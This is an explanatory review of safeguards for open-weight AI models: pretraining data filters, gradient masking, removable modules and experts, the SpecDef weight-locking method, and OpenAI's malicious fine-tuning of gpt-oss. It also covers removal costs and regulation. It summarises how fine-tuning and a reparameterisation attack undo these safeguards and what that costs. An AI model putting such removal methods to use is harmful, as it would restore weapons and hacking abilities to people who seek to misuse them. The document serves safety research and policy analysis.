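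Restoring the missing knowledge costs more in larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones. It is less clear whether this cost rises faster than the cost of the original training. In their study, larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover. Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend for medical text. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more training data and Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

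Filtering should last longest where the missing material is hard to get. A buyer can download viral proteins, but may find it much harder to get unpublished laboratory methods. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data as well as filtering it. Their results support this. Leaving out one group of viruses mainly harmed the model's performance on that group, so the model could not easily make up for the missing data by learning from other viruses.

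### Evo 2

The best-known released model with this kind of filter is Evo 2, which learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this weakened the model's performance on human viruses.

Two groups have since tested how durable the safeguard is. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes of the kind its developers had excluded, which improved some of its abilities that could be misused. There is no version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data to compare against, so nobody can say whether fine-tuning fully restored those abilities.

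*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases, such as when the model is fine-tuned on one species and tested on another of the same genus. More worryingly, a simple classifier trained on Evo 2's internal representations, with no fine-tuning of the model itself, predicted the effects of mutations and the virulence of viruses about as well as one based on a model trained without the filter. Evo 2 had evidently learned something relevant to these viruses from the rest of its data, even though this did not show in its ordinary output.

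GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes from both studies that such filters slow or deter attackers but do not block them. That is a fair reading, and the protein study published since supports it.

### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Filtering requires the developer to find the dangerous text before training and train without it. Several groups have instead tried to train on all the text but steer the dangerous knowledge into a small part of the model, which the developer deletes before release.

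Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking. They reserved a small share of each layer for biology and trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia. The training software treated each article according to its label:

- For biology articles, it updated only the reserved weights.
- For articles labelled as something else, it switched the reserved weights off, so the model learned to work without them.
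- For unlabelled articles, it trained the whole model as usual.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. They compared the resulting model with one trained under a weak filter, which left out biology articles, and one trained under a strict filter, which also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much biology text it took for each model to match an unfiltered one.

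| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking was therefore about as durable as filtering. Its main advantage is that it still works when some text is unlabelled. Once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount.

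Filtering also made the Wikipedia model worse at other subjects, which it learned as if it had been trained with 5 or 6 percent less computing. This general weakness may explain part of its resistance to fine-tuning. When the researchers compared the model with a weakly filtered one that was equally good at other subjects, the two regained the filtered knowledge at about the same rate in the later stages of fine-tuning.

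Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to four subjects by adding separate modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. After a single training run, they could remove any combination of the four modules from the model. Filtering would have required five runs to produce the five versions they compared. The results stayed close to those of filtering in models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

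When half the training text had no labels, modules limited knowledge of the removed subjects better than filtering did. On those subjects, the modular model performed as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60 percent of its training, while the filtered models matched one that had completed 85 percent. But Roland and colleagues tested recovery with only about half a million tokens per subject, compared with 305 million in Deep Ignorance. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the ability, as with filtering.

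### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Both masking and modules require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to achieve the same separation in existing models. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token.

REX adds eight new experts to each layer, starting from copies of the existing experts that respond most specifically to hazardous text. It then trains the model so that hazardous text changes only the new experts and ordinary text changes only the old ones. The developer deletes the new experts and uses a light version of RMU to suppress any hazardous knowledge that remains. The developer can also keep a copy of the complete model for approved researchers.

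The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions. The table gives WMDP scores for Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 35 billion weights.

| Version | Biology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 57.6% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 43.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 28.2% |
| The same model after ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0% | 35.9% |
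| Fine-tuned with the new experts attached, then deleted | 42.8% | 27.3% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row. After the same fine-tuning, a model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1 to 78.3 percent on biology, while their own model reached only 42.8 percent. The result is useful to a developer, who can fine-tune first and delete the experts just before release.

The row above it is more relevant to buyers, who never have the deleted experts. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the biology score back to 63.0 percent, almost exactly where it had been before RMU. Fine-tuning probably undid the RMU but not the effect of the deletion. Deleting the experts had removed about a third of the score above guessing, which suggests that most of the knowledge was still in the rest of the model.

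The researchers had taken the life sciences out of the fine-tuning data, so the fine-tuning was not meant to restore the model's knowledge of biology. A buyer who fine-tuned on biology papers would probably restore more of it. The method also lowered Qwen3.5's general knowledge score from 82.4 to 77.2 percent, with much of the loss in biology and health.

### Abilities that filtering can't isolate

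Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small number of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it doesn't work on general tendencies, such as using abusive language or complying with harmful requests. Other researchers trained models on text with toxic material removed, and those models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models and found they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. A model doesn't need specialised knowledge to produce abuse, and it may need some examples of abuse in its training data to recognise it.

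A developer can still train a model to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary requests no more often. It apparently recognised medicine as an unfamiliar subject. The model trained with document filtering did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

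Hacking is harder to leave out of training because much of it is ordinary programming. Someone who can read unfamiliar code, find mistakes in it and write working programs already has most of the skills needed to exploit a flaw. Leaving out texts about hacking removes terminology and known techniques, but the model can still learn those skills from harmless code. A developer could presumably prevent this by leaving out programming as well, but that is one of the main things people use these models for.

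No published study seems to have tested directly whether filtering can remove hacking skill while leaving programming skill intact. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap substantially, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method". Their own security module doesn't answer the question, because they trained it on computer security papers, put most of the program code into the main model, and measured only how well the model predicted such papers. A model could do badly on that test and still be good at finding flaws in software. The WMDP security questions used by Jin and colleagues have the same weakness, because they test knowledge rather than skill.

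## How hard could a released model be to change, even in principle?

Tests can show that a particular safeguard failed, but not whether a better one could hold. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, the paper by Rosati and colleagues behind the relearning tests described earlier, also proves mathematically that a developer can slow down ordinary fine-tuning by rewriting a model's weights before release, and that an informed attacker can undo this at moderate cost. There is also a simpler economic limit, because nobody will pay more to remove a safeguard than it would cost to build the same model without it.

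### Why a sharply curved surface slows training

Training changes a model's weights to reduce its error, which is like moving downhill on a landscape where height represents error. The training program usually calculates only the slope at the current point, and the learning rate sets how far each step goes. In a narrow valley with steep sides, a long step lands higher up the opposite side than where it began. The steps therefore have to be short, so progress along the valley floor is slow.

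The steepest bend in the landscape sets the limit. If L measures that curvature, a safe learning rate is about 1/L. For the best method that uses only slopes, on a simple bowl-shaped landscape, this many steps are enough:

steps ≈ √(2 × L × D² ÷ ε)

D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and ε is how close the error must come to its lowest value. In the worst case, no method of this kind does fundamentally better. Raising the curvature, L, by a factor of 10,000 therefore multiplies the number of steps by 100. Real models have much less regular loss landscapes, but the guarantees for them also get worse as L rises.

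A developer who wants training to take more steps could try increasing D, but a pretrained model already starts close to good settings for most tasks, and attempts to move it further away have not worked. Traps in the landscape are rare and hard to find, and training can often escape them, so L is the remaining option.

Past a certain point, curvature can also leave no learning rate that works. Many language models stop learning at rates below about one millionth, because the changes to the weights become too small to matter. If the curvature is high enough, any rate above that floor wrecks the model.

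### Raising the curvature without changing the answers

A model with two weights shows how this is possible. Suppose its output is a × b × x, where x is the input. It gives the same answers with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 1,000 and b = 0.001. But adding 0.001 to b changes the output for x = 1 by 0.001 in the first version and by 1 in the second. The curvature of the loss along b is a million times higher in the second version, so training has to take far smaller steps.

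Each layer's weights stretch the incoming list of numbers more in some directions than others. Rosati and colleagues proved that the largest of these stretches puts a lower bound on the curvature. A developer can therefore raise the curvature by increasing that stretch, without calculating the curvature directly. For a model with 8 billion weights, the direct calculation would mean filling a table of 64 billion billion numbers.

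Spectral Deformation (SpecDef) multiplies the largest stretches in a few layers and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. It runs once, before release. Treating ten layers of OpenAI's 20-billion-weight open model took less than 15 seconds.

The researchers tested SpecDef on a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which they had unlearned hazardous biology. With a multiplier of 10,000, fine-tuning broke the model almost at once at all five learning rates tested, and its biology score ended at around 20 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Three training methods designed to cope with curvature also failed when the multiplier was high enough. Without fine-tuning, even a multiplier of a billion changed the model's scores on ordinary tests by no more than about one point.

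The theorem guarantees that a large enough multiplier exists, but a developer has to find it by trial and error. When the researchers tried to train an 8-billion-weight model to comply with harmful requests, some runs succeeded until the multiplier reached a million. On the 20-billion-weight model, 1,000 was too low and 10,000 was enough.

SpecDef's main drawback is that it blocks all fine-tuning, including the harmless kind. A hospital could run the model but could not adapt it to its own records. Many buyers choose open weights because they can adapt them, so few developers are likely to release a general-purpose model with this defense. Rosati's group has since worked on raising the curvature only for particular subjects.

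### What the limit covers

Rosati and colleagues' second main result proves that an attacker who knows the developer has raised the curvature can restore fast training without changing the model's answers. Doing so makes the model larger, and the computing and memory it needs grow roughly in proportion to its size.

The developer can't solve this problem by choosing a bigger multiplier, because the attacker's work depends on how many zeros the multiplier has. In theory, going from a thousand to a million only doubles that work. The researchers checked this on a small model with 360 million weights, after treating all its layers.

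| SpecDef multiplier | Size of model the attacker needs, compared with the protected one |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times |
| 1 million | about 6 times |
| 10 million | about 10 times |

The attack's cost rose somewhat faster than the theory predicts, but the developer still had to raise the multiplier a hundredfold to make the attack two and a half times as expensive. At the highest setting, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, which still fits on a gaming graphics card. The researchers have shown the same recovery on an 8-billion-weight model only when SpecDef protected a single layer. A fourfold increase would be a much bigger obstacle with a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

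The proof covers defences that work by raising curvature. It also shows that, under assumptions most current models roughly satisfy, changing the weights is the only way to raise curvature without limit, so no improved version of SpecDef can avoid the problem.

The paper's argument doesn't cover most of the defences that other researchers have proposed. The main text comes close to claiming that it does, describing every method that delays harmful training as open to the same attack. But an appendix reports that TAR, RMU and the other unlearned models have nearly the same stretches as the original Llama, so they must resist training in some other way. The researchers suspect that these defences leave the model on a locally flat part of the landscape, where there is little slope for training to follow. They write that their framework does not rule out such methods as a class.

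They did find the existing ones fragile. At the lowest learning rate, seven unlearned models had stayed below the 60 percent target for 510 steps. After a change that left their answers intact, six of them reached it in an average of 23 to 196 steps. This evidence covers only seven models, and a future defence of the same kind might do better.

### Does missing knowledge guarantee slow learning?

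Data filtering also falls outside the theorem, because it leaves knowledge out instead of making the weights hard to train. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that a model with no trace of the dangerous material is not guaranteed to be slow to learn it.

Their simplest example is a model with one weight, a, that should return its input x, which is either 1 or −1. Its output is a × x, so when a = 0 it always answers 0. The error is ½(a − 1)², so a single training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and every answer is then correct. The model started with no information about the task, but its structure made the task easy to learn. The filtered protein models may have recovered with little training for a similar reason.

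The same paper questions how much of the resistance in Deep Ignorance came from filtering. The researchers rewrote the filtered and unfiltered models without changing their answers, then trained them on biology test questions. After rewriting, the filtered model learned the questions about as quickly as the original unfiltered one. Rewriting the unfiltered model to slow its learning made it learn more slowly than the original filtered one.

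Rosati and colleagues' data don't quite support their conclusion that the resistance O'Brien's team measured is an artifact of how the weights were written down. On questions left out of the training, the filtered model still reached only 54 percent, compared with 60 percent for the unfiltered one, and each figure comes from three runs of 293 steps. Rosati's team also trained on test questions, which is easier than learning the subject from documents, as O'Brien's team had tried to make their models do. But the experiments do show that the number of training steps needed can depend heavily on things unrelated to what the model knows, so the earlier figure of 10,000 steps is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would need. In their discussion, Rosati and colleagues more carefully describe the result as a limit on guarantees and say that filtering can still be useful.

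### Accidents and attackers

Rosati and colleagues distinguish between safety, where nobody is trying to remove the safeguard, and security, where someone is. Their method, SpecDef, could help with safety. A company that fine-tunes a model on ordinary documents can weaken its refusals without noticing. With SpecDef, the training would visibly fail. A version limited to harmful subjects would be more useful, because the company could still do the training it wanted.

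They consider slower training not worth pursuing as a security measure. It might deter people with little skill or money, but they say it would not stop a state that wanted to use the model to develop weapons. They suggest exploring hardware that proves which software it is running, and forms of encryption that let someone use a program without being able to read it. With either, the buyer would no longer hold weights that anyone can freely edit.

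A weak lock may still have some legal value. Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, who described an early version of the method in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, compare it to the digital locks on films and music. Many countries have laws against breaking such locks, even easy ones. If courts treated a training lock the same way, a developer could sue a company that removed it, though this would do little to deter an anonymous attacker.

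### The cost of starting again

Suppose someone found a defence that avoided all these problems. Its value would still have a ceiling:

attacker's cost = the lower of (cost of removing the safeguard) and (cost of getting an equivalent model another way)

If training a model from scratch costs $10 million, a safeguard that costs $50 million to remove gives no more protection than one that costs $10 million to remove. A forum post about open-weight safeguards and biological risk applies this argument to Evo 2, a DNA model, based on its estimate that the model cost about $10 million to train.

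The real ceiling is probably lower, because the original training covers much that an attacker doesn't need, while fine-tuning can concentrate on the dangerous part. Another developer may also have already released a similar model without the limit. For example, a buyer who wanted the hacking skill that Moonshot had filtered out of K3.1 Pro could have downloaded DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which did better on Moonshot's test.

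The ceiling also falls every year. The post uses estimates by the research group Epoch AI that each year computing gets about 1.4 times cheaper and better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Together, these make training about 4.2 times cheaper each year. At that rate, the cost of training a model like Evo 2 would drop below $100,000 in a little over three years (the post says about four). With cheaper hardware alone, it would take almost 14 years.

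The same arithmetic shows how strong a safeguard has to be today if it is to last. Suppose the aim is to keep the cost of removal above $10,000 for three years, so that governments and laboratories have time to prepare other defences:

cost needed today = $10,000 × (yearly fall in cost)³

| Yearly fall in cost | Three-year fall | Cost needed today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.7 times | about $27,000 |
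| 4.2 times | 74 times | about $740,000 |

The post puts the cost of undoing Deep Ignorance at about $200, so that cost would have to be about 140 times higher in the first case and 3,700 times higher in the second. Maiwald and colleagues estimated only $50. The estimates probably differ because O'Brien's team reported the time for four fine-tuning runs, which comes to about $170 at Maiwald's prices, while an attacker needs only one. Starting from $50, the cost would have to be about 550 times higher in the first case and 15,000 times higher in the second.

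The slower rate is the safer assumption, since anyone who rents computing benefits from cheaper hardware. The faster rate is much less certain because better methods tend to arrive in jumps, which makes a past average a poor guide to the next three years. Epoch's estimate is also for the computing needed to reach a given level of performance, which matters to someone building a new model. It may not apply to someone fine-tuning an old one, because a fixed number of steps on a fixed model gets cheaper only as hardware does. But better attacks can suddenly cut the number of steps. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, the strongly filtered Deep Ignorance model passed 60 percent on the biology questions in about 126 steps at the highest learning rate.

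### Would larger models be harder to repair?

All of these prices are for models with about 7 billion weights, and the largest open models have hundreds of times as many. The post assumes that cost follows a simple rule:

cost = C₀ × (N ÷ N₀)ᵏ

C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ weights, N is the size of the larger model, and k describes how quickly the cost grows with size. If k is 1, a model ten times as large costs ten times as much to repair. Given a cost of $200 at 7 billion weights, one can calculate how large k must be to keep the cost above $10,000 for three years.

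| Model size | k needed if costs fall 1.4 times a year | k needed if costs fall 4.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 700 billion | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 2.8 trillion (the size of K3.1 Pro) | 0.8 | 1.4 |

When the post appeared, its author knew of no published measurements of k for any safeguard, but thought k might be below 1 because larger models learn from fewer examples and are better at inferring missing knowledge from related material.

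In the protein study by Maiwald and colleagues, the computing needed for recovery rose by a factor of 32 to 83 as models grew from 150 million to 3 billion weights, which corresponds to a k of 1.2 to 1.5. The researchers had also expected larger models to recover from less data. Larger models did improve faster with each step, but filtering had left them further behind, which outweighed the faster learning.

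These results are more encouraging for very large models than the post was. They suggest that filtering a 70-billion-weight model would not be enough, but that the barrier might last three years for a model the size of K3.1 Pro if hardware is the only thing that gets cheaper. The evidence is thin, though. From 650 million to 3 billion weights, the last part of the range, k was between 0.7 and 1.2, so the growth may be slowing. K3.1 Pro is also more than 900 times as large as the biggest model in the study. Nobody has measured this for dangerous knowledge in a language model across such a range.

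### Data, skill and help from AI agents

These calculations count only the price of computing, but an attacker may find suitable data harder to get. For filtered models, that data could cost hundreds of times as much as the computing, going by the estimate of O'Brien's team. Cheaper chips don't reduce that cost. But it protects only models that truly lack the knowledge, and it disappears when the data is public or when someone shares a collection they have already made.

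Skill is a weaker barrier. Maiwald and colleagues note that some people who might misuse a language model can't currently fine-tune one. They expect AI agents to erode this barrier, because AI companies are explicitly trying to automate AI research. If agents can do the work, the remaining barrier is the price of computing and data, as they assume.

It is also unclear whom a $10,000 barrier would stop. As the post points out, someone who can pay to make and test a biological weapon can probably afford another $10,000, and the cost of laboratory work may already exclude most people who can't. Computer crime needs no laboratory, so the same barrier would be a larger share of the total cost and might deter more people.

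## How do developers and governments judge a model whose limits can be removed?

A developer can't take back weights after publishing them, so it has to estimate beforehand what other people could turn the model into. Many developers have checked how often a model refuses harmful requests, which measures only the version they release, and buyers can change that version. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI ran a more direct test. It removed the model's refusals, trained the model to be as dangerous as OpenAI could make it, and measured the result.

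### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and their OpenAI colleagues call this test malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a similar model from scratch. This attacker is far better equipped than the engineer who removed Llama 2's refusals for less than $200.

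The researchers made several modified versions of the model and kept the weights private. One version complied with nearly every unsafe request and still scored as well as before on general tests. They trained the others further in biology or hacking, using OpenAI's most effective internal methods. They trained the biology version on specialist material and gave it a web browser. They trained the hacking version on 264 competition puzzles, each of which requires breaking into a program or cracking a code to find a hidden piece of text.

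OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions behind the test. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model has High capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The second question was whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

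To answer the first question, the researchers compared the modified models with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. To answer the second, they tested three existing open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test of the modified gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with existing open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how in biology | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
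| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |

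Testing only the released version can be misleading, as the written answers show. That version scored zero because it always refused. After the researchers removed the refusals and added the extra training, the model scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20 percent. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that.

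Extra training in hacking made little difference. The score on professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. None of the models, including o3, could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. An attacker could let the model try repeatedly, but the researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but they would probably attract attention on a live system.

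The researchers also checked whether limiting the training data had helped. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half before pretraining gpt-oss. The researchers removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut this way, and it did no better at biology than gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues contrast this result with the success of filtering in Deep Ignorance. But the result is weak evidence against filters that remove nearly everything on a subject, because half of a large collection may still be enough to learn from.

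### Why OpenAI released the model

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability, even after fine-tuning with the company's best tools. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and they write that these findings contributed to the decision to publish.

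The second part of this reasoning concerns added risk:

added risk = risk with the new model available − risk with only the existing models available

Releasing an open-weight model changes little if anyone can already download one that is nearly as good. Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little about an open-weight model after its release. Their comparison was also fairly cautious, because they fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not its open rivals, which probably made its lead look larger than it was.

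### Objections to the test

Wallace and colleagues raise one of the most serious objections themselves. A series of releases, each adding little, could bring open models up to High. If each new model scored three points above the best existing one, ten releases in a row could pass the comparison and leave open models scoring 30 points higher. The researchers therefore say developers should also consider absolute risk.

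Open models have since improved enough to make this a practical concern. The modified gpt-oss could not complete a simulated network attack unaided in 2025. By late 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved about four in five tasks that involved real software flaws, even with Moonshot's limits. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but a developer that compares its next model with K3.1 Pro is using a much more dangerous baseline than OpenAI did.

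Another objection concerns the comparison with o3. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and pointed out that o3 had already exceeded the expert baseline in three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find errors in protocols, so whether a model counts as High could depend heavily on this one test.

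OpenAI has not published the scores that would put a model at the High level. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Outsiders can see that the modified gpt-oss generally did no better than o3, but not how close either came to High. The margin may have been small, because OpenAI had recently begun to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

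OpenAI improved the test in response to METR's review, correcting a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance and adding training material closer to what ProtocolQA measures. The model card lists nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted. METR counts eight, including five of the six it considered most urgent. The urgent recommendation it does not count as adopted was to publish clear criteria for High.

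But the review was narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what METR published. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether the weights should be released. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

The test may also have missed the worst case. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they did not pretrain the model on the documents that had been filtered out. METR also raises a case that OpenAI had ruled out of scope, in which a biology start-up heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the result for others to build on. A test like this can show that a model is dangerous, but a reassuring result applies only to the methods the testers tried, and the weights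 remain available as those methods improve.

Malicious fine-tuning is much more informative than counting refusals. It is probably the best available way to estimate the risk of an open release, as long as the developer repeats it with current methods for each new model.

### What other developers have disclosed

Other developers have given outsiders less information. Meta's documentation for Llama 4, an open-weight model from 2025, mentions expert-designed tests of whether the model could help someone plan or carry out an attack with chemical, biological or other weapons. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that Meta had not disclosed the methods or scope of those tests. Moonshot used a form of the added-risk comparison in 2026, when it tried to keep K3.1 Pro from extending the frontier of hacking capability.

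Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a model for software development and office work, on 1 December 2026. The company's safety framework calls for a risk assessment before every release, covering weapons of mass destruction, hacking and automated AI research. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) describe the assessment of an earlier Amazon model, Nova 2.0 Lite. An assessment of a model with public weights, like Ergo, would also need to cover copies fine-tuned for harm, as OpenAI's did.

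The coding scores in Amazon (2026) give a rough idea of how Ergo might do in an added-risk comparison. K3.1 Pro, which had been available for about a month, beat Ergo on the public tests DeepSWE (77.9 to 74.2 percent) and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (63.3 to 46.2). Ergo did better on FrontierSWE v2 (31.5 to 29.3) and on Amazon's private software tasks (65.4 to 58.6). None of these tests measures hacking, but Moonshot's experience suggests that hacking skill largely follows coding skill. If so, Ergo adds fairly little to what attackers could already download.

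### Who is responsible for a modified model

AI laws mostly regulate companies that train large models. They usually don't cover someone who removes a model's safeguards on a small budget, although ordinary criminal law still applies to what that person does with the modified model.

In the European Union, the AI Act puts the main duties on a model's provider, normally the company that developed it. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the rule of thumb is that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

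Very few people who remove a limit will come near that threshold. The fine-tuning run that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models took 0.06 percent as many tokens as the original training. An attacker would have to do more than 500 times as much fine-tuning to count as a provider. The threshold makes sense as a way to spare small companies paperwork, but the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is.

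The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI puts more of the burden on the original developer. Under the code, companies with the most capable models should make sure their safeguards can withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, and should take account of how they release the model. No published safeguard for open weights could meet a strict reading of this standard. A developer would have a better case if it could show, as OpenAI tried to, that the model is not very dangerous even without its safeguards. OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

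California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, counting any later fine-tuning they do. They must publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Someone who downloads such a model and fine-tunes it with little computing falls below the threshold and does not have to publish a report.

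The US government's plan for testing advanced models exempts open-weight models, at least for now. The plan follows a June 2026 executive order, and companies take part voluntarily. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three unnamed people familiar with the policy as their sources for the exemption. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), reports that the plan covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that open models may have to be reviewed later if their abilities increase sharply. The administration had not published the plan by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system.

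The exemption has some logic, since closed models are more capable and officials will usually see a dangerous ability in them first. But nobody can recall an open model if officials find the danger late, which is a reason to examine open models earlier.

Governments have much more control over hosted models than over downloaded ones, as an episode in June 2026 showed. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. No order could have switched off a model that people had already downloaded.

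China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, make whoever offers a service to the public in China responsible for the content it generates. A company that modifies an open-weight model and sells access to it there is therefore responsible for what the model generates. The rules don't cover someone who runs a modified copy privately. In October 2026, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware. The ban could affect the original developers if officials treat a public download as an export.

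### The case for release

Companies that want open weights mostly cite control as the reason. Amazon says its customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. A hospital or bank that does this does not have to send confidential records to an AI company, and no supplier can change the model or cut off access to it, as Anthropic did with customers in June.

Open models also tend to cost less. *Media Monitor*, the news site Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that researchers and businesses like being able to retrain and combine the models. It also cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, who thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models. Nvidia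 would gain from this because it sells chips to anyone who runs a model.

Supporters also argue that open models make safety research and defence easier, and some experts compare them with open-source software. The comparison holds for finding problems but is much weaker for fixing them, because most users of a program want to install a corrected version, while someone who has removed a model's refusals has no reason to install a version that restores them.

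The added-risk argument is strongest when a new model is no better than those already available. It can't justify releasing the most capable open model, because no other open model matches it. The argument is also weaker when the new model is compared with a closed one. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate what attackers could get from a closed model by tricking it or splitting up harmful requests. But OpenAI can watch for such attempts and close accounts, so an open model with the same score may carry more risk.

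### The case for waiting

Those who favour more caution point out that developers give up control when they release a model's weights. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Anthropic published a report in September 2026 arguing that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in the outcome, as Nvidia does. But Anthropic is right that a developer gives up control of a model that anyone can download and modify.

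One developer's restraint achieves less if others don't do the same. Within about two months of Anthropic's report, K3.1 Pro and Ergo had both come out, and each beat GLM-5.3 on most of the coding tests in Amazon's comparison. American rules can't do much about models that Chinese companies publish. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall describes the popularity of these models as a sign that safeguards that depend on the developer have limits.

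A developer can also delay publishing the weights through a staged release. It first offers the model as a hosted service or to selected users, watches for unexpected uses, and publishes the weights later if it finds no serious problems. This lets the developer find mistakes while it can still correct them. It also gives defenders a head start on work such as repairing software flaws that the model can find. The value of waiting depends on competitors. Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so if a developer waits much longer than that, someone else may already have published an equally capable model.

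Casper and co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, Hugging Face and several universities take a position between these two. They accept that open weights spread power and make research possible, and they don't call for a ban. But they warn that open models could soon cross critical capability thresholds, and that researchers know much less about protecting them than about protecting closed ones. They list 16 unsolved technical problems, covering filtering, tamper resistance, tests on deliberately modified models, staged release, and ways to trace where models go and how people use them.

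They write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful changes "sufficiently onerous". They also want developers to publish their methods and test results along with the weights. Developers often don't say, for example, how much data they filtered out, which makes it hard to learn why one filter worked and another failed.

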